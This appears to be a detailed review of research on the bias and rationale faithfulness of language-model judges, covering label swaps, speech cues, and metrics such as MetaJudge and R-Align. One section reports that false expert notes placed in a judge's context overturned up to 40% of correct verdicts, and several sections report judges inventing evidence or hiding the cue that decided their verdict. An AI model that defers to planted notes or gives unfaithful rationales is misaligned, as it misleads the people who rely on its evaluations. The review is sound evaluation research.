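Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of judgments that flip when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the difference in how often the judge chose the first response. Some values for gender are negative, which would be impossible for a share of flips.

The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs with date labels and behaves as follows:

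| Behaviour when the labels swap | Pairs | Chooses response 1 when it is "2025" | Chooses response 1 when it is "1950" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the newer label | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always picks the older label | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always picks response 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Always picks response 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 45 |

The difference in selection rates is 20 points, but 40 verdicts flipped. If $b$ pairs out of $n$ follow the newer label and $c$ follow the older one, then

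$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{share of flips}=\frac{b+c}{n}$$

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the first formula but are all counted in the second. GPT-4o's selection rates of 72 and 42 are compatible with anything from 30 to 86 flips in 100 pairs. The large shifts can therefore be read as minimum numbers of flips. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, changed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts on stories.

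Small shifts are harder to interpret. They ranged from −6 to 4 points for gender labels, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender. But a judge that favoured men on some questions and women on others could produce the same numbers, so the results show only that no judge consistently favoured one gender.

The difference in selection rates does have an advantage, because random flips tend to cancel. Some judges change their verdict when they receive exactly the same prompt again. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about 9% of cases on one set of questions. That study sends every original prompt twice and uses the repeat as a baseline:

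$$\text{excess}=\text{share changed by the cue}-\text{share changed by a plain repeat}$$

If a cue changes 15% of verdicts and a plain repeat changes 9%, the excess is 6 points. The label-swap studies used each model's least random setting but did not include a plain repeat for comparison. To measure how often a label matters, researchers should report how many verdicts flip in each direction and how many flip on repetition.

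Cue acknowledgment has a different problem because it is averaged over all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. In the invented example, 100 pairs judged twice produce 200 rationales. If 50 of them mention the date, the reported rate is 25%, whichever pairs they belong to. The 40 pairs that flipped have 80 rationales. If all 50 mentions are in those 80, the judge disclosed the date in 62.5% of the rationales where it mattered. If all 50 are in rationales for the other pairs, the judge never disclosed the date where it mattered.

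For that reason, Qwen3-235B's 57% on factual answers doesn't show how often it mentioned the date when the date changed its verdict. A rate of zero doesn't have this problem, since a judge that never mentions the label doesn't mention it in the flipped cases either. The most striking results, such as Claude 3 Haiku's, therefore stand. They show omission, but as Zaman and Srivastava argue about hints, silence about a cue doesn't prove that the stated reasons played no part in the verdict.

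A judge can also mention a label without relying on it. On factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen3-235B in 46%, but their verdicts shifted by 0 and −3 points. Some of those rationales may have noted the label in passing. An auditor who searched rationales for mentions of labels would flag these two judges for ethnicity and miss Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent stories.

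### Newer judges

All the judges in the label-swap studies are old models, and newer ones resist some of these cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two other language-model judges from 2026. It counted a cue as a bias only if the excess was clearly above 5 points. By that standard, none of the five was biased by a statement that most people preferred the worse answer, or by a famous model's name attached to that answer. Emotional wording still changed verdicts, and adding an invented citation to the better answer made judges less likely to choose it. The study did not analyse the short explanations the judges wrote, so it provides evidence about bias but not about omission.

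Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, did look at the explanations. They built pairs of answers with the same content and made one look more scholarly by adding source titles, citation markers and quoted snippets. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%, although all three could have declared a tie. Extra length alone did not explain the effect, and source labels alone were among the strongest triggers.

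When the version with citations won, nearly 100% of these judges' rationales contained words about sources or citations, and they often described the answer as better supported or more verifiable. Both versions had the same content, so the rationales disclosed the cue and presented it as a merit. A word search can't establish that the citations decided each verdict, since a rationale might mention them in any description of the answer. Still, the result suggests that rationales mention cues that sound like good reasons and omit those that don't, such as an author's age.

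The preference for citations here does not necessarily conflict with the aversion to them in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, where GPT-4-Turbo had invented the citations. Some were implausible, so distrusting them could have been reasonable.

A false label can mislead judges even when they can check the work themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files after an agent had finished a task. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident that the agent had left some requirements unmet or, for failed runs, that it had met them all. They ran each judge three times with the note and three times without, took the majority verdict in each case and compared it with an automatic check of the task. Depending on the judge and the set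 of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been right without it. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run overturned about one in ten.

One agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. With or without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it failed the run when the note was included and passed it otherwise.

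To find out how such reversals happen, Brown and colleagues had three models compare each judge's work with and without the note. The models sorted every harmful reversal into one of three groups:

- Over-trust: the judge reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note.
- Hallucination: the judge invented evidence or a requirement to justify the new verdict.
- Under-investigation: the judge stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

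Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In these cases the judge's findings contradict its verdict, so a careful reader might notice the error. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often invented evidence or stopped early. Inventing evidence is the plainest form of rationalisation, and a reader could detect it only by checking the files. These percentages depend on the three models that sorted the reversals, which had the right answer and had to assign each case to exactly one group. One of them was Opus 4.7, which therefore helped to sort its own reversals.

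The Claude judges were also somewhat more likely to give in to the note when they had investigated for longer. The correlation was weak (about 0.2), and task difficulty could explain it, since harder tasks may both take longer and leave a judge less sure. But it gives no reason to expect a judge to resist a false suggestion simply because it has investigated for longer.

### Louder, richer and happier speech

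A cue can be a property of a recording rather than a written label. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) audited six judges of speech quality by changing one property of a recording at a time. Five of the judges could compare two clips and explain their choice. For these comparisons, the researchers played the clips in both orders and counted a tie as half a win. They also collected 449 judgments from 15 human listeners, because people may have good reasons to care about some of these properties.

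To change the volume, they raised a clip by 6 decibels, which doubles the signal's amplitude and leaves the speech otherwise unchanged. To make speech richer, they paired sentences with the same meaning, such as a short statement that other settlements worldwide are called Perth and a wordier version. For emotion, they used recordings of the same actors reading the same sentences in different moods. The table shows how often judges and listeners chose the changed clip, where 0.5 means no preference.

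| Change | Judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Happy instead of neutral | 0.531 | 0.407 |
| Sad instead of neutral | 0.403 | 0.217 |

The clearest gap between the judges and listeners is for richer wording, which all five judges preferred and listeners hardly did. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the short clip gained no advantage when the researchers padded it with silence or repeated its sentence. Three of the five judges also clearly preferred happy speech, while listeners leaned towards neutral. Volume is a poor reason to call one speech system better than another, but listeners liked louder clips at least as much as the judges did.

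The rationales rarely named the property that had changed. For richer wording, between 0% and 3% of rationales mentioned length and none mentioned richer content. For volume, the researchers analysed one judge, UniSRM. None of its rationales used a word such as "loud", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude, level or decibels. They all used general terms such as prosody, naturalness or quality.

The figures for volume are weaker evidence of omission than they seem. UniSRM chose the louder clip 57.5% of the time, only slightly above chance, so volume probably decided few of its verdicts and there was no reason for most rationales to mention it. The cue acknowledgment rate has the same averaging problem.

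UniSRM's reaction to silence is much stronger evidence. Adding a second of silence at each end of a clip lowered UniSRM's preference for that clip to 0.069, so the silence must have decided most of the verdicts. Yet none of its rationales mentioned silence, and only 1.25% mentioned padding or a leading or trailing gap. When UniSRM scored the clips one at a time, 86% received the same score with and without the silence, so the effect appeared only in comparisons.

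Repeated sentences were easier for the judges to name. Four judges mentioned the repetition in 5.7% to 27.9% of rationales, and for three of them a mention carried some information about the verdict. UniSRM chose against the clip with the repetition in 80.6% of the cases where it mentioned the repetition and 45.1% of the cases where it didn't, and the other two showed a similar pattern.

Huo and colleagues searched for particular words, so they could miss a property that a judge described indirectly. One judge, comparing a sad and a neutral reading of the same line, described the sad one as flat, slow and full of pauses, and scored it 2 out of 10, compared with 9 for the neutral reading. It had detected real differences but treated them as signs of an artificial voice, without considering that the speaker might be expressing sadness. A word search for "sad" would count this as an omission,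 even though a reader would learn much from the explanation, including what the judge got wrong.

### When the label changes the explanation

So far the question has been whether a judge names a cue. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ask whether a cue changes the explanation itself, including when the verdict stays the same. They define a standard called cue invariance. Let $X$ be the texts that the judge should consider, $C$ the cues it should ignore, $r$ its verdict and $e$ its explanation. The judge is cue-invariant if

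$$\Pr(r \mid X, C)=\Pr(r \mid X)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

where $\phi$ is some measurable feature of the explanation, such as how strongly it praises detail. The first equation requires the cue to have no effect on how likely each verdict is. The second requires it to have no effect on that feature of the explanation, on average. If adding the word "expert" leaves the verdict at A but makes the judge praise A's "authority", the first equation can hold while the second fails.

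The experiments used five small judges from before 2025, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared two summaries of a document, and the prompt described one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. In most of the experiments, the same language model had in fact written both summaries, so neither label gave a reason to choose. There were five conditions:

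- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: the labels designated as correct.
- Flip: the same labels exchanged.
- Placebo: official-looking badges with no information in them.
- Reveal-after: exchanged labels first, followed by a correction.

The table shows how many times out of 1,000 a judge with a plain prompt chose summary 1. The last column gives the number of ties across the first four conditions when the judge used the researchers' proposed remedy.

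| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Ties with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 923–937 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 917–924 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 816–825 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 872–885 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 890–897 |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, so the first equation fails for every judge, but the judges may not have followed what the labels meant. A judge that favoured summaries labelled as a language model's work should have moved to summary 2 when the labels were swapped. With the labels either way round, all five judges chose summary 1 more often than in the blind condition. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the result with swapped labels as a shift away from a misleading cue, but the counts would fit equally well if the presence of any label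 pushed these judges towards summary 1.

Correcting the labels also had a large effect. When the researchers told a plainly prompted judge that the labels had been swapped, it changed its verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same.

To study the explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues selected the cases in which the verdict was the same with and without labels. They converted the two explanations to numerical vectors that represent their meaning and measured the drift between them:

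$$\delta(x,y)=\frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites, so a drift of 0 means no change. A judge might prefer summary 1 both times, but praise its accuracy in the blind condition and its "modern, fluent style" when a label attributes it to a language model. The label's effect would then show up only in the drift.

They report an average drift of 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. By their own formula, these values imply cosines between −0.50 and −0.62, as if the two explanations had nearly opposite meanings. That is implausible for two short paragraphs that defend the same choice between the same summaries. The figures may come from a different calculation, and they are not good evidence of how much the explanations changed. Even a plausible drift would not prove that either explanation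 was false, since a choice can have several true reasons.

The researchers also tested whether the wording of the explanations moved towards the favoured label. They scored an explanation 1 if it was closer to a description of that label, 0 if it was closer to a description of the other and 0.5 if it was closer to neither. Mistral had the highest average, about 0.43. Explanations with no lean would average 0.5, so Mistral's score doesn't show that the labels influenced the wording unless explanations written without labels scored even lower.

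Their most persuasive evidence of rationalisation comes from a different experiment, in which they padded one summary with redundant text. The drift was a believable 0.14 to 0.18 for plain prompts. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, such as praising the longer summary for its detail. This praise is false because the padding added no new content, even if it accurately reflects what swayed the judge.

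Asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency did not help. With that prompt, 48% to 70% of explanations fitted the padding, and verdicts moved towards the padded summary by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for the plain prompt. Making one summary sound more confident had a similar effect. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a preference it already has, but the difference between the prompts is modest and the study gives no confidence intervals.

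### Fixing the evidence before the preference

The remedy in Tapwal and colleagues, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, separates gathering evidence from choosing. The judge works in three steps:

1. For each summary and each criterion, it writes a short note that quotes the passages it relies on. It may not give a score or a preference.
2. The notes are then fixed, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only those notes.
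3. The scores are added up to produce the verdict, and the judge justifies it by reference to the notes.

The procedure is meant to stop a judge from choosing first and finding evidence afterwards. With it, the labels barely changed the number of ties or the balance of the remaining verdicts. Judges changed their verdict after the correction in only 5% to 22% of cases. When one summary contained padding, verdicts moved towards that summary by at most 2 points, and 15% to 26% of explanations fitted the padding.

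Most of this stability comes from ties, which made up about 82% to 94% of the verdicts. Two people who checked 100 of these pairs found no clear winner in 94 and 92 cases, so a tie was usually right. But a judge that answered "tie" to everything, with the same explanation every time, would also satisfy both invariance equations, so researchers also need to test the procedure on pairs where one response is better.

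Zhao and colleagues found this danger with stricter prompts, which can stop judges from favouring citations but also from recognising a better answer. They wrote pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations lacked a necessary step in its support. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. When a prompt told judges to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called most of the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, a deliberate stress test, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time.

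A procedure with two separate calls avoided that loss. In the first call, a model removes the citations and records each answer's conclusion, how completely it is supported and any unsupported claims. In the second, a judge compares the two records. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time, but the procedure cost more than five times as much as a single call. The result is encouraging for methods that settle the evidence before reaching a verdict, although the first call already records what is missing and so may do much of the judging.

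Demanding evidence helped much less when judges were faced with a false expert's note. Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work out each task's requirements, cite an observation for each one and pass the run only if it had evidence for all of them. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced it to 5%, but also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

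The two results are compatible. Fixing the evidence first prevents a judge from inventing support for a choice it has already made, but it can't help much when the judge already has the right evidence and defers to someone else, as in most of the Claude judges' reversals. The checklist was also a weaker version of the remedy, because it didn't fix the evidence before the judge could form a preference. In Tapwal and colleagues' prompt, the labels remain visible while the judge writes its notes and can still affect which passages it quotes, so hiding them is safer where possible.

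Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only summaries, reported no confidence intervals or variation between repeated runs, and relied on automatic measures of the explanations, whose results may change with the scoring method. They did not measure the resources the extra steps use. Because the judges were small and old, the result is a reason to try the procedure on current models but doesn't show how well it would work on them.

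### Verdicts that barely depend on the response

All these remedies assume that a judge's verdict depends on the response it is judging. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested that assumption on 500 medical conversations from HealthBench. For each conversation, they had a model write a response that met a rubric criterion and another that violated it. They then asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, whether each response met the criterion.

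In 493 usable pairs, the judge passed the good response and failed the bad one only 37.7% of the time. It did the opposite in 17.8% of pairs and gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4%. Tossing a coin for each response would get both right 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time, so the judge did better than chance, but not by much. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some failures may still come from ambiguous criteria or badly written responses.

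They also kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama. These figures are harder to interpret because a response can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a response that doesn't discuss urgent care neither recommends it nor advises against it. In most cases the judge found both versions unmet, and some of those verdicts may have been right.

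In a further test, a small classifier that saw only the rubric criterion predicted the judge's verdict with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from learning which criteria are harder to meet, which would not indicate a fault in the judge. But the failures to reverse suggest that the wording of a criterion also pushes this judge towards a verdict, whatever the response contains.

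Bagaria and colleagues did not examine rationales, but their experiment suggests a simple way to test them. If a judge fails a response because it "does not give the correct dose", a researcher can add the correct dose and ask again. If the judge still fails the response but cites a different fault, the missing dose was at most part of the reason. If it gives the same reason again, it has missed the added dose.

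## Correctness: do the judge's reasons match those of a competent reader?

A judge's reason is correct if it is true and a competent reader would count it in deciding the case. A person can check a single rationale by reading it alongside the responses. To compare judges across thousands of cases, researchers need a score, which they usually get by comparing each judge's reasons with those human experts gave for the same cases.

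### From free text to a score

Counting shared words doesn't work, because two people can make the same point in different words. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare individual reasons instead, with a procedure they call MetaJudge. Most of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They took their cases from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which experts compare two responses to a prompt and explain which they prefer. The procedure has four steps:

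1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments into separate reasons. It keeps specific complaints that the responses bear out, merges duplicates, and drops vague remarks and points on which the experts contradict each other.
2. The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. The researchers fix the length of the list, for example at five, so that a judge can't raise its score by listing everything it can think of.
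3. A grading model compares the two lists and scores possible matches from 0 to 1. A full match needs the same evidence and conditions. A reason that says only that one response is illogical, without saying where, scores 0.
4. The procedure pairs each expert reason with at most one of the judge's reasons, and each of the judge's with at most one of the experts', so as to get the highest total.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for matching expert reason $i$ with the judge's reason $j$, and $\pi$ a set of pairs in which no reason appears twice. The total for one case is

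$$S=\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' reasons that the judge recovers. Over $N$ cases, where case $k$ has total $S_k$ and $H_k$ expert reasons,

$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Suppose the experts made two complaints about a recipe: it omits the oven temperature, and it includes nuts although the user is allergic to them. A judge that makes both points in a single reason can match only one of them, so it scores 50%. The rule prevents one broad reason from counting as several matches, but it also penalises a judge that puts two good points in one sentence.

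A judge gets partial credit when it notices something relevant but doesn't explain it. In one case, two responses continued a story about characters from the manga series *Naruto*. Response A introduced a dragon called Hinata, although the story already had a character of that name. The experts complained that this was confusing, that A strayed from the prompt, and that it barely described the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as judge, wrote only that A has a Hinata dragon. The grading model gave this 0.25 and found no match for the other two complaints, so the judge scored 0.25 out of 3, or 8.3%.

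Wang and colleagues kept cases with three to seven expert reasons. The resulting test has 1,000 cases, with an average of 4.37 expert reasons per case. The cases are split equally among general conversation, programming, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks.

### Two judges with the same verdict

A user asked for "powerful ads for Tips" that suggest playing a game in advance to relieve stress, and added "count limit 100". Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three options under a heading that described them as under 100 characters. The experts preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models acting as judges, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The table shows which of the experts' reasons each judge gave.

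| Experts' reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, and B does | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters, and B doesn't | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |
| Score | 75% | 0% |

o3-mini wrote that B describes its ads as under 100 characters, uses emojis and labels each option clearly. It cited B's claim about length and not the length itself. The experts' last reason counts against B, the response they preferred. o3 made the same point and explained that A's faults were more serious. A test of verdicts alone would give both judges full marks.

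Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Researchers normally use that term for a model that behaves well during training to conceal different goals. In the slogan case, o3-mini picked the right response and gave poor reasons for it, but nothing there suggests that it was concealing anything.

The same pattern held across the 19 models that Wang and colleagues compared, all released over the previous year. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but recovered far fewer of the experts' reasons. Even the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

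That ceiling is hard to interpret without knowing how a human expert would score. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring: a judge limited to five reasons can recover at most 71% of a list of seven. Experts also differ in what they mention. In one case, a user insisted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised a "Geoffrey Hurd". The experts preferred a response that said no source supported this. From the comments of three experts, GPT-5 extracted three complaints about the other response:

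- It suggested without evidence that Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers, had called himself "mesmerized".
- It didn't reject the user's claim.
- It digressed about metaphors.

One of the three experts complained only about the missing evidence. Scored the same way as a judge, this expert would get 33%, even though the list includes their own complaint. A judge that finds 40% of the points on such lists may therefore be closer to an individual expert than it seems.

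Wang and colleagues checked whether the scores are stable. They read 93 of GPT-5's lists and found that they reflected the experts' comments. When they replaced the grading model, a version of Qwen3, with DeepSeek-R1, the scores hardly changed ($R^2$ = 0.983, with a typical difference of 0.006). They also built a second test of 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators. The ranking of the models was similar (a rank correlation of 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to first place. These checks support the ranking of judges, but they are weaker evidence that the graders match reasons as a person would, since two language models can make the same mistakes.

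### Right verdicts without the decisive reason

*R-Align* uses a coarser test than MetaJudge. A meta-judge picks out the decisive points in the reference rationale, then answers yes or no on whether the judge's rationale explicitly includes them. Vague praise and invented faults both fail the test.

In the example, a user says that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A sympathises and offers some advice in a bulleted list. Response B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. According to the reference rationale, A is better because it is empathetic. A judge that chooses A because bullet points are easy to scan reaches the right verdict but fails the check, because its reason doesn't match the reference.

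If a judge gets $C$ verdicts right out of $N$, and $M$ of those have a rationale that passes, the three measures are

$$\text{label accuracy}=\frac{C}{N}$$

$$\text{spurious correctness}=\frac{C-M}{C}$$

$$\text{fidelity score}=\frac{M}{N}$$

The fidelity score is therefore the accuracy multiplied by one minus the spurious correctness. RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge, has an accuracy of 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and a spurious correctness of 59.0%. Out of 1,000 cases, it gets 747 right, but in 441 of those (59.0%) the rationale misses the decisive reason. The remaining 306 cases have both the right verdict and the right reason, which gives a fidelity score of 30.6%.

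The table compares RRM-32B with other judges on the same cases. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Judge | Label accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Fidelity score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
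| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |

Accuracy varies by less than 6 points across these judges, while the fidelity score varies by 43. Someone choosing a judge by accuracy would see little difference between RRM-32B and GPT-5, which matters if the judge will supply the reward for training another model.

Longer thinking often goes with better reasons, but not always. *R-Align* concludes that spurious correctness falls when a model thinks before judging. It fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But for DeepSeek-V3.2 it rose from 24.9% to 29.5%, and it also rose on the study's two other collections.

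These results are much higher than those from MetaJudge, but the two measures differ. When GPT-5 was right, its rationale passed about 88% of the time, whereas no model recovered much more than 40% of the experts' reasons in MetaJudge, which used cases from the same collection. A judge that finds the decisive fault and misses three lesser ones would pass in *R-Align* and score 25% in MetaJudge. MetaJudge also counts cases in which the judge's verdict was wrong. The fidelity score is more useful for checking whether the judge had a good reason for its choice, while rationale consistency is more useful for feedback on everything wrong with a response.

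### Reasons for wrong verdicts

A judge can also write a persuasive rationale for the wrong choice. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose a response or declared a tie, and gave reasons covering relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. A judge's verdict counted as wrong if it differed from that person's.

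The researchers then showed some of the judges' rationales to readers who could see neither the prompt nor the responses, and asked which choice each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from only 2%. So the reasons usually fit the verdict even when it was wrong, and checking whether they fit would catch few errors.

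Rationales for right verdicts covered more of the human reasoning (36% to 39%) than those for wrong verdicts (21% to 23%). Some of this gap is unavoidable, because arguments for the same verdict usually share more points than arguments for different verdicts. The estimates also come from a model that predicts whether one text implies another, and Mikhailov and colleagues did not check its coverage scores against human judgment.

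*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested how well models predict the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Human annotators scored how comprehensive the models' reasoning was in 60 instances, and these scores had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the prediction was correct. With so few instances, the study can't rule out a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to trust a verdict because its reasoning is comprehensive.

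### Experts grading criticisms directly

Experts can also read the judge's reasons and say whether they are right, which removes the need for a reference list. Pisupati and colleagues did this in *Counsel*, where judges criticise the individual steps of customer-service and data-science agents. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, gave the criticisms one of three labels:

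- **Spot on:** the step contains an error, and the criticism explains it correctly.
- **Poor reasoning but correct location:** the step contains an error, but the explanation is wrong or inadequate.
- **Should not have flagged:** the step contains no such error.

All three experts labelled the same 15 runs so that the researchers could measure their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.78. One expert labelled each remaining run.

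Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge was right about the location roughly 88% of the time and about the reasoning roughly 65% of the time. Their published counts, pooled across all tasks and agents, give slightly lower figures:

| Judge | Criticisms | Spot on | Correct location, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
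| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |

When Qwen3 or the high-effort GPT-OSS found a real error, about three in ten of their explanations were still poor. A developer who fixed what those explanations described could leave the actual fault in place. Reasoning effort made a large difference for GPT-OSS. The type of task mattered more for Qwen3, whose criticisms were spot on 63% of the time for customer service and 43% for data science.

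The experts could see the whole run, including what happened after the step in question, while a judge saw only the steps up to that point. The experts may therefore have given poor labels to some criticisms that looked reasonable at the time.

Counsel measures false alarms but not missed errors. The two require different denominators:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{real errors flagged}}{\text{all flags}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{real errors flagged}}{\text{all real errors}}$$

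The experts in Counsel reviewed only the flagged steps, so the total number of real errors in the runs is unknown. If a judge correctly flagged one of a run's ten errors and nothing else, Counsel would show its 100% precision but not its 10% recall.

The judges' counts are comparable because all the judges examined the same runs. Qwen3 has slightly higher precision than the high-effort GPT-OSS, but it found 216 real errors, while GPT-OSS found 362. GPT-OSS may be the better judge for someone who wants to find as many errors as possible, despite its additional false alarms.

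### Valid reasons that are not on the list

A judge may give a good reason that is missing from the reference list because no expert mentioned it or because the processing removed it. In the Thatcher case, one expert pointed out that the minister's first name was Douglas. Douglas Hurd did serve under Thatcher, so this was a sensible objection to a response that turned to Geoffrey Howe instead, but GPT-5 dropped it from the list as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the same case, it raised Douglas Hurd itself and got no credit for the point. It still scored 100% because its other reasons covered the three complaints on the list, but a judge that gave only this reason would have scored 0.

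As this case shows, MetaJudge doesn't penalise a judge for giving reasons that aren't on the experts' list, whether those reasons are valid or false. A judge that matches all three expert complaints and invents two more faults also scores 100%. Rationale consistency therefore measures how many of the experts' reasons a judge found, but it doesn't measure how much of what the judge wrote is true.

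Reference reasons can also depend on a debatable reading of the prompt. The user who wanted ads for Tips didn't say whether "count limit 100" meant characters or words. The experts and o3 all assumed characters. If the limit was in words, both responses are well within it, and the complaint about A's length no longer applies.

*R-Align* acknowledges that several lines of reasoning may support the same verdict, but argues that this is a minor problem in practice. Strong judges such as GPT-5 rarely fail its check, which suggests that good judges converge on the same decisive reasons. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because if there were many equally good lines of reasoning, strong judges should fail more often.

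But language models can also converge on reasons that people don't share. In *PRIMEAPE*, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.46 among the five best judges and 0.28 between those judges and the human annotators. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. Similarly, in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three model judges ranked the systems they were grading in the same order but were a poor substitute for the human annotators. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a reference rationale contains every reason a person would accept.

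### One model as author and examiner

In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference rationales, graded the judges against them and was also one of the judges. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three collections. A model is likely to rate reasoning like its own highly, so this result should be treated with more caution than the others.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of three human experts into one rationale, with instructions to treat their findings as true. The other two collections, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, record only which response won, so the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro the winner and asked it to explain why that response was better. If it found no important difference, it was to justify the result with minor factors such as tone or formatting. Reasons written to fit a known label are rationalisations, even when they are sensible, but the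 researchers used them as the standard for assessing the judges' reasons.

Gemini 3 Pro's spurious correctness was 5.6% on HelpSteer3, and 1.7% and 1.6% on the two collections for which it had written the reference reasons from the labels. Other strong judges also did better on those two collections, so Gemini's agreement with its own reasons can't explain the whole drop. But on PPE-Preference, one of the two, Gemini chose the recorded winner only 62.7% of the time, less often than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. When it did choose the winner, though, its reason almost always matched the reference reason it had written.

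*R-Align* includes one human check of the grading. People examined 53 of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts on HelpSteer3 and decided whether each rationale agreed with the reference. Measured against their answers, Gemini 3 Pro's grades had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.904. This supports Gemini's grading of another model's rationales, but it doesn't test the reference rationales or Gemini's grading of its own work. The gap between RRM-32B and GPT-5 is better supported than Gemini's lead over GPT-5, because neither RRM-32B nor GPT-5 wrote the reference rationales or graded any answers.

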